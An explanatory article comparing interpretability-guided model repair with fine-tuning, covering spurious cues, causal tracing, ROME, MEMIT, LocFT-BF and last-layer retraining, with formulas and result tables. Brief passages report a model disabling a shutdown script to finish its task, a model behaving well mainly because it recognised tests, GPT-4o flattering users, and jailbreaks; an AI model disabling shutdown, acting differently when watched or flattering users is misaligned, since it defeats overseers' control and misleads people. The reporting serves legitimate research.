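# Does interpretability-guided model repair beat blind fine-tuning?

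## Two ways to repair a model and how to compare them

Model repair means changing a trained machine-learning model to remove a specific fault while keeping the rest of its behaviour. Developers need it because training leaves models with unintended habits, which may include relying on a misleading cue, misbehaving when a hidden trigger appears, or giving harmful advice. One approach is blind fine-tuning, in which developers train the model further on corrective examples and the training procedure alone determines which parts change. The other is interpretability-guided repair, which draws on research that tries to explain how models arrive at their outputs. Developers first study the model's internals to find what carries the fault, then use that finding to decide what to change, where to change it, or how.

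To illustrate both kinds of repair, suppose a company uses a language model to sort incoming emails into complaints and enquiries. Most complaints in the training data were written on phones and ended with the line "Sent from my phone". The model now treats that line as a sign of a complaint, so it labels a polite question about opening hours a complaint if it was typed on a phone. Researchers call such a cue a spurious feature because it predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the task.

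One developer collects 200 emails sent from phones, half of them enquiries, and trains the model further on them. A second developer takes the same 200 emails, compares the model's internal activity with and without the signature line, finds one component that responds to the line, and switches it off. Either repair might work. To judge which is better, we need to know what each developer changed and what else changed with it.

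### Inside the model

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to them. The model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and they stay the same from one email to the next. Its activations are the numbers it computes from those weights for each email.

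Most current language models are transformers, whose layers have two main parts. The first consists of attention heads, which move information between tokens. For each token, a head assigns shares that add up to one across the tokens it can draw on, then brings in information from each in proportion to its share. A head that gives "phone" a large share can carry the signature line's influence to the last token, where the model produces its answer. The second part processes each token separately, using many small units called neurons. Heads, neurons and whole layers are all components, meaning parts that a developer can change individually.

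Fine-tuning runs the model on an example, measures the error with a loss function L, and moves every weight w a small step against the slope of the error:

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η is the step size. The method is convenient because it doesn't require knowing what any single weight does. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a form of it that trains fewer parameters. It freezes a weight matrix W and adds the product of two thin matrices, W' = W + BA, training only B and A. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which holds about 16.8 million weights, LoRA with an inner width of 8 trains 65,536 numbers.

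### Finding and removing the cause

The second developer usually starts with activation patching. She runs the model on an email with the signature line and on the same email without it. She then repeats the run with the line, replacing one head's output with its output from the run without the line. If the answer changes from "complaint" back to "enquiry", that head carries the cue. Repeating this for every head shows where the fault is, a step researchers call localisation.

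Ablation removes a component's contribution. The crudest version sets the component's output to zero. Setting it to its average over many emails is gentler, because later layers are adapted to inputs of a certain size, and a zero may make them malfunction for reasons unrelated to the fault.

Often the culprit is no single component. A concept may correspond to a direction, a vector in the space of activations along which emails with the line differ from emails without it. A simple way to find one is to subtract the average activation of one group from that of the other and scale the result to unit length. Given such a direction d and an activation x, one removes it by projection:

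x' = x − (x·d)d

The product x·d measures how far x extends along d, and the formula subtracts exactly that much in the direction of d. With d = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (3, 1), x·d is 2.6 and x' is (1.44, −1.08), which has no component along d. The part of x at right angles to d is unchanged. A developer can do this while the model runs, which is one form of steering (adding or removing a direction in the activations), or make the change permanent by applying the same projection to the weights that produce x.

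All this presupposes a concept to look for. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are for the case where nobody has one in mind. An SAE is a second, small network that rewrites activations as a few active features out of many. Its encoder computes f = ReLU(W_e x + b_e), where ReLU sets negative values to zero and f has many more entries than x. Its decoder then tries to rebuild the activation as x̂ = W_d f + b_d. Training minimises the rebuilding error plus a charge for active features:

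‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i

Some designs drop the sparsity penalty and keep only the k largest features. Either way, the SAE must describe each activation with few features, and these are often easier to interpret than neurons, since a single neuron may respond to several unrelated things. Each column of W_d is the direction for one feature, so a developer who finds a feature that fires on signature lines has a direction to remove. The SAE never reconstructs activations perfectly, though, and anyone who looks only at the features will miss whatever is in the reconstruction error.

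### Three jobs, and how blind is blind

Interpretability can help repair a model by finding the fault. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) use SAE features to list the concepts that separate preferred from rejected answers in a training set, before any training happens. An ordinary method, such as filtering the data, can then fix the fault. Interpretability can also help choose where to intervene, for instance by identifying the one layer that fine-tuning may change. Its most demanding use is to supply the edit itself, as when a direction is used directly in the projection formula.

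Success at one job is weak evidence of success at the others. Basu (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tested language models on 400 clinical cases, 144 of them hazardous. Linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations, separated hazardous from harmless cases with an area under the ROC curve of 98.2%, where 50% is chance. The model's own answers lagged 53 percentage points behind the probes. Although the probes detected hazards well, none of the four internal methods Basu tried for correcting the hazards the model missed fixed more than a minority of them.

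Fine-tuning is seldom wholly blind. The first developer already knew that the signature line was causing the fault; if he had learned this from an SAE, his 200 emails would have depended partly on interpretability. A diagnosis can also determine which weights are trained. In *Weight-space programming and mechanistic interpretability for model editing in particle physics*, Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and Petersen (2026) compared LoRA with SAE edits and with weight-space programming, in which AI agents inspect and rewrite weights. But they let LoRA train only modules in the part of the network where their own analysis had located the fault. Fine-tuning the whole body and classifier also removed most of the fault, but it removed more than half of the model's response to real physical changes in its input as well. The better baseline's advantage is therefore partly due to the diagnosis.

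### What a fair test measures

The gain on the fault comes first. Raw scores are hard to compare between studies, because one fault is mild and another severe, so it helps to express the gain as recovery:

recovery = (edited score − faulty score) / (reference score − faulty score)

Suppose the faulty model correctly sorts 60% of enquiries sent from phones, and a reference model, trained from the start on emails without signature lines, correctly sorts 90%. After the second developer's edit, the faulty model scores 84%. Recovery is (84 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 0.8, or 80%. A negative figure means that the repair made the model worse. A figure above 100% may mean that the repair went too far and the model now treats the signature line as a sign of an enquiry. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues report roughly the complement, a "remaining error" that falls towards zero as the repair improves.

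The formula needs a sensible reference, which is easiest to get when researchers have planted the fault themselves. Bhalla and colleagues rewrote 5% of their training data to teach a model unwanted traits, then checked whether their interventions returned each trait to its level in the unpoisoned model. When a fault arises naturally, researchers have to choose the reference, and their choice can make a repair look better than it is. Recovery is also less reliable when the faulty and reference scores are close together. If the gap is three points, one point of noise moves the result by a third.

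A repair can score well on recovery and still leave the model useless. For example, a model that answered "enquiry" to everything would score 100% on phone enquiries, a recovery of 133%. The second measure is therefore side effects, meaning changes a repair makes to behaviour it was meant to leave alone. The test for side effects has to be chosen carefully, because a misleading cue often helps on ordinary data, and removing it can lower the score there without damaging anything worth keeping.

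A third measure is transfer, which is whether the repair also works for "Sent from my tablet", for another company's mail, or when the same model drafts replies instead of sorting. The last measure is how much data and computation the repair takes, including the search for what to change. Switching off a head is quick, but finding it, or training an SAE to find it, may take far longer than the fine-tuning run it replaces.

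The comparison also needs controls. In the invented case they might come out like this:

| Change | Phone enquiries sorted correctly | Recovery | Desktop emails sorted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (faulty model) | 60% | 0% | 91% |
| Reference model | 90% | 100% | 91% |
| Ablating the located head | 84% | 80% | 90% |
| Ablating a random head | 63% | 10% | 89% |
| Prompt: "ignore signature lines" | 72% | 40% | 91% |
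| Fine-tuning on the same 200 emails | 87% | 90% | 88% |
| Script that deletes the line | 89% | 97% | 91% |

The random head matters because almost any damage can weaken a fault a little. If a random component of equal size did as well as the located one, the localisation would have contributed nothing. The prompt requires only one sentence and no access to the internals. Fine-tuning needs the same data, and ideally the same care in choosing its settings, or else the comparison measures how much effort went into each method. *Pando* (2026), a benchmark for interpretability methods, compares each method that uses the model's internals with a black-box method, which uses only inputs and outputs. Both work from the same transcript of queries and answers. Where the models explained their own decisions faithfully, plain prompting matched or beat every method that used internals.

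The script is the control that researchers most easily forget. It outperforms every other method in the table, so a sensible company would use it and leave the weights unchanged. Changing the weights is justified only when a script cannot do the job, for example when the cue is a writing style that no rule can delete.

### Why researchers began to ask for such tests

For years interpretability papers mostly compared their methods with other interpretability methods. In February 2023 Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, opened a series of twelve posts, *The Engineer’s Interpretability Sequence*, by complaining that the field had produced much research but few tools that help with real problems. The second post, *EIS II* (2023), tells a parable based on a real failure. In 2015 users found that a Google image-recognition service often labelled black people as gorillas. In the parable Alice,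 a gifted interpretability researcher, traces the neurons and weights involved and publishes five kinds of evidence for her account. Another researcher uses her account to edit the model, which then starts to label many gorillas as humans. Bob, who knows nothing about neural networks, notices that the training data contains few black people. He has the model retrained on better data, which mostly fixes the problem without side effects.

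Casper wrote both endings, so the parable is not evidence about which method works better. It does support his rule that engineers should judge different classes of solution by the same standard. In the replies to the post, one reader pointed out that Google's actual remedy, at least as of 2018, was to stop labelling anything as a gorilla, which belongs with the scripts. Another defended judging young technologies more leniently, arguing that early electric cars were worse than petrol cars in every respect except promise, and that people judged them separately until they caught up.

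Google DeepMind's interpretability team ran such a test on SAEs, its own favourite tool, in March 2025. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues wanted to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts disguised by jailbreaks (wordings meant to get round a model's safeguards) that were absent from the training data. They expected a probe built on a few SAE features to generalise better than an ordinary linear probe because it would be less able to pick up accidental cues. The ordinary probe was nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A probe on a single SAE feature could not fit the training data. A probe on about twenty features could, but it did distinctly worse than the ordinary probe on the new prompts. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The team made SAE research a lower priority.

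This result is weaker evidence against interpretability as a whole than people often claim, because Smith and colleagues tested detection, not repair, and the winning linear probe also works on the model's internals. Their SAEs were useful for one thing, finding formatting differences between the harmful and harmless prompts, such as closing brackets, which the team then removed. Even that advantage looks small, because *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) found that simple methods detected spurious correlations about as well.

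In August 2025, Potts, an interpretability researcher, conceded in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that, as far as the public knows, analysis of the model's internals played no part in fixing GPT-4o's extreme flattery of its users. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it with better training and a new system prompt.

By December the DeepMind team's doubts had changed its research strategy. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) announced that the team was moving away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely and towards "proxy tasks", objective tests that stand in for a real safety goal. The team advised trying the simplest methods first and designing new ones only if these fail. In one case, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it had finished a set of maths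 problems. The researchers read the model's written reasoning, suspected that it was confused about which instruction took priority, and clarified this in the prompt. The model then complied every time, so they did not need to examine its internals.

Another of the team's examples points the other way. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in existing tests, largely because it had become good at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for that recognition, misaligned behaviour appeared at a rate of roughly 8%. Corrective data would have been hard to make, since the model could tell artificial test material from the real thing. The researchers derived the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better. This repaired a measurement more than a model, but it suggests that knowledge of the internals could help where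 good corrective examples are hard to make.

In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) ask that interpretability methods beat prompting and fine-tuning on ordinary measures, generalise across settings, and leave unrelated abilities intact.

### The case for understanding anyway

Some researchers doubt that such comparisons are the right way to judge interpretability. David Bau's *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025) answered the DeepMind post with a history of Venetian glassmaking. According to Orgad and colleagues, he argues that nobody can yet tell which techniques will turn out to be useful. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* (2026) argues that, because interpretability has overhead that black-box methods do not, the comparisons select work that performed well enough, which may not be the work that explained anything.

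Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI writing in a personal capacity, defends ambitious interpretability on practical grounds in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He compares repair without understanding to fixing software by toggling vaguely relevant settings until it runs, which gives a fix that works for unknown reasons and fails without warning. Someone who knows why a fix works can better predict which changes will break it. He adds that the ambitious programme's progress can be measured. Explanations that once took more than two dozen whole attention heads now take about half a dozen much smaller parts, though in models that his team trained to be simpler inside. A critic replied under the post that humans cannot fully understand a large network because it contains too much detail, and that anything less than full understanding is hard to distinguish from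 the pragmatic approach.

Part of Gao's claim can be tested. If understanding makes a repair more robust, guided repairs should lose less of their effect than fine-tuning does when the inputs, the task or the model changes. Scoring both repairs only on the examples used to build them would not reveal that advantage.

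## Correcting stored facts: located edits against fine-tuning

Some of the facts that language models learn in training are wrong or go out of date. Correcting one is a convenient test of guided repair because the fault is small and researchers can check whether the model still gets neighbouring facts right. Locating the fault and then changing the weights there had an early success on this task, but the idea faced a serious challenge a year later.

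### Tracing a fact

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) investigates where GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers, stores facts. It uses causal tracing, a form of activation patching that runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown".

The first run is normal. The researchers record the probability of "Seattle" and every hidden state, meaning the vector the model holds for each token after each layer. Before the second run they add random noise to the vectors for the subject's tokens, "Space Needle", and the model mostly loses the answer. The third run repeats the noisy one, except that they put back a single hidden state from the first run, at one token and one layer, and let the computation continue from there. The effect of that state is how much of the answer comes back:

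indirect effect = P(Seattle | noise, one state restored) − P(Seattle | noise)

Over 1,000 facts, the noise cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring one state recovered up to 8.7 percentage points on average. States just before the answer had a strong effect, as expected. Surprisingly, so did a second group in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject ("Needle" here), well before the answer.

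Meng and colleagues then tested which part of the layer was responsible. At that token, restoring the output of the MLPs (multilayer perceptrons, which contain the neurons) recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention recovered only 1.6. They had to restore ten neighbouring layers at a time, because restoring a single layer's MLP had almost no effect. They still proposed that the middle MLPs retrieve facts about a subject when the model processes the subject's last token, that attention later carries the result to the end of the prompt, and that any one of these MLPs could store a given fact.

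### Writing a new fact into one matrix

Their editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), puts this proposal to work. An MLP has two weight matrices. The first produces a pattern of neuron activity k, and the second, W, turns that pattern into the output Wk. ROME treats W as a lookup table in which the key k identifies the subject and the value Wk holds what the model recalls about it. To move the Space Needle to Paris, W must return a new value v\* for the key k\*, while its answers to other keys change as little as possible. The solution is

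Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

ROME gets the key by running the model on short random texts that end in "Space Needle" and averaging the neuron activity at the last token. It gets the value by using gradient descent to find an output vector that makes the model continue the prompt with "Paris". A penalty discourages changes to how the model completes "Space Needle is a", so that the model still treats the Space Needle as a tower. The covariance term C summarizes the keys that ordinary text produces. Meng and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 token positions in Wikipedia. Multiplying by its inverse shifts the change away from directions common to many other keys.

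A toy version with two numbers per vector shows the arithmetic. Let the first output number stand for Seattle and the second for Paris, and take

W = [2 3; 1 −1], k\* = (1, 1), v\* = (0, 5), C = [4 0; 0 1]

where a semicolon starts a new row. At first Wk\* = (5, 0), which is Seattle. The gap to the new value is (−5, 5). Since C⁻¹k\* = (0.25, 1), the denominator is 1.25 and Λ = (−4, 4). Adding the matrix [−1 −4; 1 4] gives Ŵ = [1 −1; 2 3], and now Ŵk\* = (0, 5), which is Paris.

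But another landmark may have the key (1, 0). Its value changes from (2, 1) to (1, 2), so it shifts towards Paris too. Without the covariance term C, each number in the value would have changed by 2.5 instead of 1. The term therefore reduces side effects on common keys but doesn't eliminate them.

ROME edits one fact at a time. Its extension MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, solves for many facts together and spreads the change over several layers. In the compact form given in *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024), each layer's update is

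Δ = (M − WK)Kᵀ(C + KKᵀ)⁻¹

where K collects the new keys and M the values they should return. MEMIT handles about a hundred times more edits than earlier methods. Like ROME, it stores facts in one direction only, so "Tim Cook is CEO of Apple" and "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook" need separate edits.

### The first comparison and its baseline

To compare ROME with fine-tuning, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements for a model to adopt. It tests whether the model prefers the new answer to the old one, whether it still does when the prompt is reworded, and whether it leaves neighbours alone (other subjects for which the old answer is true, such as other Seattle landmarks). These are the results for GPT-2 XL on 7,500 records:

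| Method | New answer preferred | Reworded prompts | Neighbours still right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a cap on weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Fine-tuning either damaged neighbouring facts or failed to carry the edit over to reworded prompts, while ROME avoided both problems. In 2022 this looked like clear evidence that understanding the model led to better repairs.

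However, the fine-tuning baseline was minimal. It trained one MLP matrix on one prompt, with no rewordings to learn from and no other facts to preserve. ROME had random opening texts, a penalty on changing the subject's description, and Wikipedia statistics. The opening texts alone don't explain the gap, because ROME's combined score fell only from 89.2 to 86.1 without them. Protection for other facts probably mattered more. The baseline also wasn't blind. Meng and colleagues pointed out that confining it to MLP weights already gave it the benefit of localisation, and they chose its layer by trying several.

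In *Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning*, Gangadhar and Stratos (2024) added 15 rough paraphrases and 20 unrelated facts to the training data for each of 10,000 edits, and computed the error only on the answer, not on the prompt. Trained this way with LoRA, the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J matched MEMIT on CounterFact. On zsRE, an older and easier set of factual questions, computing the error only on the answer was enough to beat MEMIT without any extra data. However, edit scores may overstate how well this method works. *Better Call SAUL* (2024) confirmed that it scores well but found that it harms the quality of the text the model generates.

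### Does knowing where a fact sits help to change it?

ROME's success seemed to confirm causal tracing, since edits worked best on average in roughly the layers where tracing showed the largest average effects. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether this held for individual facts. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J knew and tried editing each one at nine different layers. If tracing shows where to edit, an edit should work better at layers where that fact has a strong tracing effect.

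Larger tracing effects did not predict more successful edits. At layer 6, ROME's default in GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was near zero. Hase and colleagues also fitted regressions to predict edit success. The choice of layer to edit explained 94.7% of the variation by itself, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

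Those two figures overstate the case a little. ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer except the last, so tracing had little variation left to predict. The researchers repeated the analysis with MEMIT and two kinds of fine-tuning, and with other tasks such as erasing a fact or strengthening one. There the layer explained far less of the variation, 58.5% on average, which left more for tracing to explain, but tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. Restricting the first analysis to the 74 facts that tracing placed in only a few layers made no real difference.

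The 3.2 points came from a task called Fact Forcing, in which the developer adds noise to the subject, as in causal tracing, and trains the model to give the right answer despite the noise. The relationship was statistically significant but weak, and nobody needs this repair in practice. Even on this task, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using causal tracing to choose the layer.

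The layers that carry a fact need not be the best place to change it. All layers add to the same vectors, so an edit at layer 6 or layer 18 can add enough "Paris" to outweigh the "Seattle" that layers 10 to 14 contribute. Hase and colleagues suggest that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do". Tracing measures where information is present while the model processes a particular prompt, but an editor needs to know which change to the weights will alter the answer with the least damage elsewhere. The same doubt applies to unlearning, where developers try to localise hazardous knowledge in order to remove it.

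Causal tracing did not identify which layer to edit, but it was still useful for the coarser choice of component and token. It pointed to the MLPs and to the subject's last token, and ROME does work better at that token than at others.

Later studies mostly agree. The traced layer can change with the wording of a fact. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), three wordings of the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris led to layers 16, 12 and 20. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (Datta, Liu and Chhabra, 2026) compared tracing with a single fixed layer chosen by trying them all. On WikiBio, a set of biographical facts, the fixed layer reached a success rate of 0.83 in GPT-2 XL and 0.85 in Google's Gemma 3 12B, compared with 0.69 and 0.68 for tracing. The fixed layer did better even though these were the cases where it fell furthest short of the best layer for each fact.

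*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports an exception in diffusion language models, which fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. The correlation between tracing and the best editing layers was 0.98 in one model, LLaDA, but only 0.33 in another, Dream. A developer can't tell in advance which kind of model she has, so she would have to test the layers anyway.

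### Fine-tuning in ordinary batches

*Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (2025), by Yang, Tang and colleagues, disputes the other half of the 2022 result, that fine-tuning performed poorly. They read the code behind earlier comparisons and found that the fine-tuning baselines trained on one fact until the model had learned it, then moved to the next and never went back. The baselines were set up this way because editing studies usually assume that corrections arrive one at a time. Ordinary fine-tuning instead goes through the whole set several times and averages the error over small batches.

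To test the effect of this odd procedure, Yang and colleagues split 1,000 facts into five groups and trained Meta's LLaMA-3-8B on them in order. The model ended up retaining 96% of the last group but only 51% of the first. When they shuffled all the facts together and made several passes, every group ended at 97% or higher. This change alone, still with one fact per update, raised the success rate of one common baseline from 75–80% to almost 100% on both zsRE and CounterFact. Larger batches then reduced the damage to the model's general abilities. Another baseline, related to the capped fine-tuning in the ROME comparison, trained on only the last token of each answer, and its success rate stayed near zero throughout.

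Earlier fine-tuning baselines had also trained weights at locations taken from causal tracing. Yang and colleagues tried every layer of three models, with five choices of what to train in each layer, for a total of 160 runs on LLaMA-3-8B. The models learned the new facts at nearly all locations, but the locations differed in how well edits carried over to rewordings and how much general ability the models kept. The best compromise in LLaMA-3-8B was the second MLP matrix of layer 22. ROME edits the same kind of matrix, but locate-then-edit methods still usually choose early layers, according to *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026).

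The resulting method, LocFT-BF, beat the best rival by an average of 33.7 percentage points in edit success across nine model-dataset pairings of 3,000 edits each. On zsRE with LLaMA-3-8B, it succeeded on 99.0% of edits, compared with 26.2% for MEMIT and 64.5% for AlphaEdit. AlphaEdit is a newer method related to MEMIT that restricts changes to directions meant to leave preserved facts intact. LocFT-BF took about 0.3 seconds per edit, while the other two took roughly ten or more. Both located methods did better than LocFT-BF on CounterFact's reworded prompts with LLaMA-3-8B, although they train on varied contexts and LocFT-BF did not.

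LocFT-BF also scaled further. It made 100,000 edits to two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters with near-perfect success. In the largest test, 100,000 edits to Alibaba's 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, 99.8% of the edits succeeded and they carried over to 57.6% of rewordings, while the model's average score on general benchmarks fell only from 64.8% to 62.5%. Located editing has trouble with far fewer edits. In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli, 2024), ROME and MEMIT both lost earlier edits and disturbed other facts when they edited GPT-J one fact after another, though MEMIT lost a little over a third as many edits as ROME.

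These results have a serious gap. Yang and colleagues replaced the usual check on neighbouring facts with general benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics and translation. A model can pass those and still place every Seattle landmark in Paris. Jeong, Kim and Kang (2026), in *KLOD*, put the neighbour check back. After 3,000 CounterFact edits to LLaMA-3-8B they found:

| Method | Edit success | Reworded prompts | Unrelated answers preserved | General benchmarks |
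|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | n/a | 100% | 62.1% |
| ROME | 15.4% | 3.7% | 1.0% | 17.5% |
| AlphaEdit | 80.3% | 59.4% | 15.8% | 25.5% |
| LocFT-BF | 99.8% | 55.8% | 1.9% | 41.9% |
| KLOD | 99.7% | 47.4% | 44.8% | 60.8% |

LocFT-BF changed almost every answer it should have left alone, and here it also damaged general ability. AlphaEdit preserved more of those answers but still changed most of them. On zsRE, LocFT-BF preserved more than AlphaEdit (51.2% against 36.1%), so neither approach consistently has fewer side effects.

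KLOD, in the last row, fine-tunes the same matrix as LocFT-BF. Jeong and colleagues traced the damage to the error function. Ordinary training keeps rewarding the model for making the new answer more likely, which the model can do partly by pushing down all the alternatives. KLOD stops once the new answer reaches a probability of 85% and penalises changes in the relative odds of the other answers. This fix required no new finding about the model's internals. More than half of the unrelated CounterFact answers still changed, so nobody has yet made thousands of such edits without side effects.

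### Is a search for the best layer interpretability?

Calling LocFT-BF a guided repair would be a stretch, even though it changes only one matrix in one layer.

The search tries the repair at each of 160 places in the model and keeps the one that scores best, much as a developer tunes a step size. It requires a list of the model's parts but no knowledge of what any part does. Nobody called it interpretability when the original ROME comparison chose the layer for its fine-tuning baseline in the same way.

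Still, earlier findings about MLPs helped to decide which parts were worth trying. And if almost any layer can learn a new fact, that is evidence that facts aren't stored in one place. The exact location also seems to matter little. For the larger Qwen models, Yang and colleagues skipped the search and reused the layer choice from the 7-billion-parameter version, matching either its number or its relative depth, and both rules worked.

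Datta and colleagues' method is closer to guided repair. It compares the gradients for the old and new answers at each layer to predict the best layer to edit, without any trial edits. It chose better layers than causal tracing did, which suggests that evidence from inside the model can help if it measures how a layer responds to change.

### Editing the route as well as the fact

The tests so far have checked whether the model can repeat a corrected fact or answer a close rewording of the question. A useful correction should also change the model's answers to questions that depend on that fact. If an edit changes the football coach Fernando Santos's nationality, the model should change its answer about his country's head of state. Edited models often fail such multi-hop questions, which require chaining two or more facts.

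Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) argue in *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* that located edits change the components that look up a fact but neglect those that use it later. Their method, MCircKE, starts with a multi-hop question about Santos and a matching one about Lionel Messi. It estimates how much each connection between components matters to the answer by multiplying the difference in activation between the two questions by the average gradient along the path from one question to the other. It keeps the few thousand highest-scoring connections, called a circuit, and trains LoRA matrices only on the modules in that circuit.

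The baselines included ROME, MEMIT, AlphaEdit, LoRA on the whole model, and CaKE, which fine-tunes on synthetic multi-hop examples. The main results on MQuAKE-3K-v2, a set of 3,000 false edits with multi-hop questions, were:

| Method | GPT-2 Large, multi-hop | GPT-J, multi-hop | Qwen2.5-7B, multi-hop | Qwen2.5-7B, edited fact alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 24.1% | 9.8% | 31.2% | 35.9% |
| ROME | 15.0% | 23.2% | 39.0% | 85.8% |
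| CaKE | 35.0% | 56.3% | 35.4% | 84.5% |
| MCircKE | 50.4% | 59.3% | 46.2% | 87.9% |

MCircKE scored highest on multi-hop questions in all three models, leading the best baseline by 15 points in GPT-2 Large, 3 in GPT-J and 7 in Qwen. An ablation on 1,000 cases in GPT-2 Large gives better evidence that the circuit itself helped. Training only the circuit gave 67.7% on multi-hop questions, compared with 39.3% for training everything and 15.1% for training an equal number of random connections. When Zhao and colleagues added CaKE's training examples to MCircKE, it still beat CaKE in GPT-2 Large by 47.3% to 35.0%.

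The comparison with plain fine-tuning is much less convincing. After LoRA fine-tuning, Qwen recalled the edited fact only 35.9% of the time, although Yang and colleagues found that properly run fine-tuning teaches a model nearly every fact it is trained on. A model that hasn't learned a fact can hardly reason from it, and LocFT-BF was not tested. MCircKE also builds its circuit from a multi-hop question about the same chain of facts, which gives it partial information about the test questions. A developer who corrects a fact rarely knows which conclusions users will draw from it.

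Zhao and colleagues tested only single edits. Side effects were small, with scores on two general benchmarks moving by about a quarter of a point or less, but ROME also looks harmless after one edit. Circuits for different facts overlap far more than expected by chance. Developers might therefore find new circuits more easily by reusing parts of old ones, but thousands of edits would have to change many of the same components.

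## Misleading cues in image classifiers

A misleading cue can affect every input that contains it, whereas correcting a fact changes the answers to a handful of questions. A repair for a misleading cue therefore has to work on images the developer has never seen. Researchers have tested these repairs on a few shared image datasets, which makes rival methods easier to compare.

### Birds and backgrounds

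The best-known of these datasets, Waterbirds, places photographed birds on new backgrounds, and the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The background matches the type of bird in 95% of the 4,795 training images, and the other 240 show waterbirds on land or landbirds on water. A model that used only the background would therefore classify 95% of the training images correctly.

To expose this shortcut, researchers sort the test images into four groups, one for each combination of bird and background, and report the accuracy on the worst one:

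worst-group accuracy = min over groups g of (images in g classified correctly / images in g)

The background-only model would score 0% on the worst group. Real classifiers do better, but not well. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds in the ordinary way. A ResNet-50 is a common convolutional network, which scans an image with small learned filters. Its accuracy averaged 98.1%, with each group weighted by its share of the training data, but was only 74.9% on the worst group.

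The gap is wider on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which the task is to recognise blond hair. Blond men make up 1% of the images, and the same kind of network scored 95.3% on average but 46.9% on its worst group. The photographs also contain misleading cues besides gender. Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2024) found in *From Hope to Safety* that a classifier treated a collar as a sign that the hair is not blond, because many of the dark-haired men in the photographs wear suits.

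### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko and colleagues found that networks with low worst-group accuracy had still learned to recognise the birds almost as well as if the background cue had never existed. When they tested their classifiers on birds against a plain grey background, worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% to 93.7%. Even for a network trained on images whose backgrounds always matched the bird, it rose from 38.4% to 94%. The low scores came largely from the last layer, which adds up the features into a score for each class and gave the background too much weight.

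Suppose the last layer computes 1 × bird + 1.5 × background, where each feature is +1 for water and −1 for land, and a positive total means "waterbird". A landbird on water scores −1 + 1.5 = 0.5, so it is misclassified as a waterbird. If the background's weight drops to 0.1, the same image scores −0.9 and is correctly classified as a landbird, even though nothing before the last layer has changed.

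The repair follows directly. The developer discards the last layer, freezes the rest of the network and trains a new last layer on a small set in which all four groups are equally large. Kirichenko and colleagues took this set from held-out data by keeping every image in the smallest group and sampling the others down to the same size. They fitted the layer on ten such samples, with a penalty that drops irrelevant features, and averaged the weights. The results compare well with methods that train the whole network:

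| Method | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9% | 98.1% | 46.9% | 95.3% |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7% | 93.3% | 81.1% | 88.0% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 93.5% | 88.9% | 92.9% |
| Last-layer retraining | 92.9% | 94.2% | 88.3% | 91.3% |

Just Train Twice (JTT) finds the training images that a first model tends to get wrong and gives them more weight in a second round. Group DRO gives more weight to the group on which the model currently performs worst, and it requires a group label for every training image. Average accuracy drops mostly because the cue no longer helps.

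Whether last-layer retraining is blind is debatable. A developer can use it without studying her own model, but the reason for retraining only that layer came from a finding about internals, that a simple classifier fitted to the network's activations could recover the right feature. This finding seems general enough that nobody has to repeat the analysis for each model.

Last-layer retraining can't add a feature the network lacks. ImageNet is a large collection of everyday photographs, and classifiers trained on it rely on texture more than people do. Retraining only the last layer on images with altered textures raised the share of decisions based on shape from 21.4% to 34.0%. Training the whole network on those images raised it to 81.4%, but accuracy on normal photographs fell from 76.0% to 60.3%.

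### Rewriting a rule from one example

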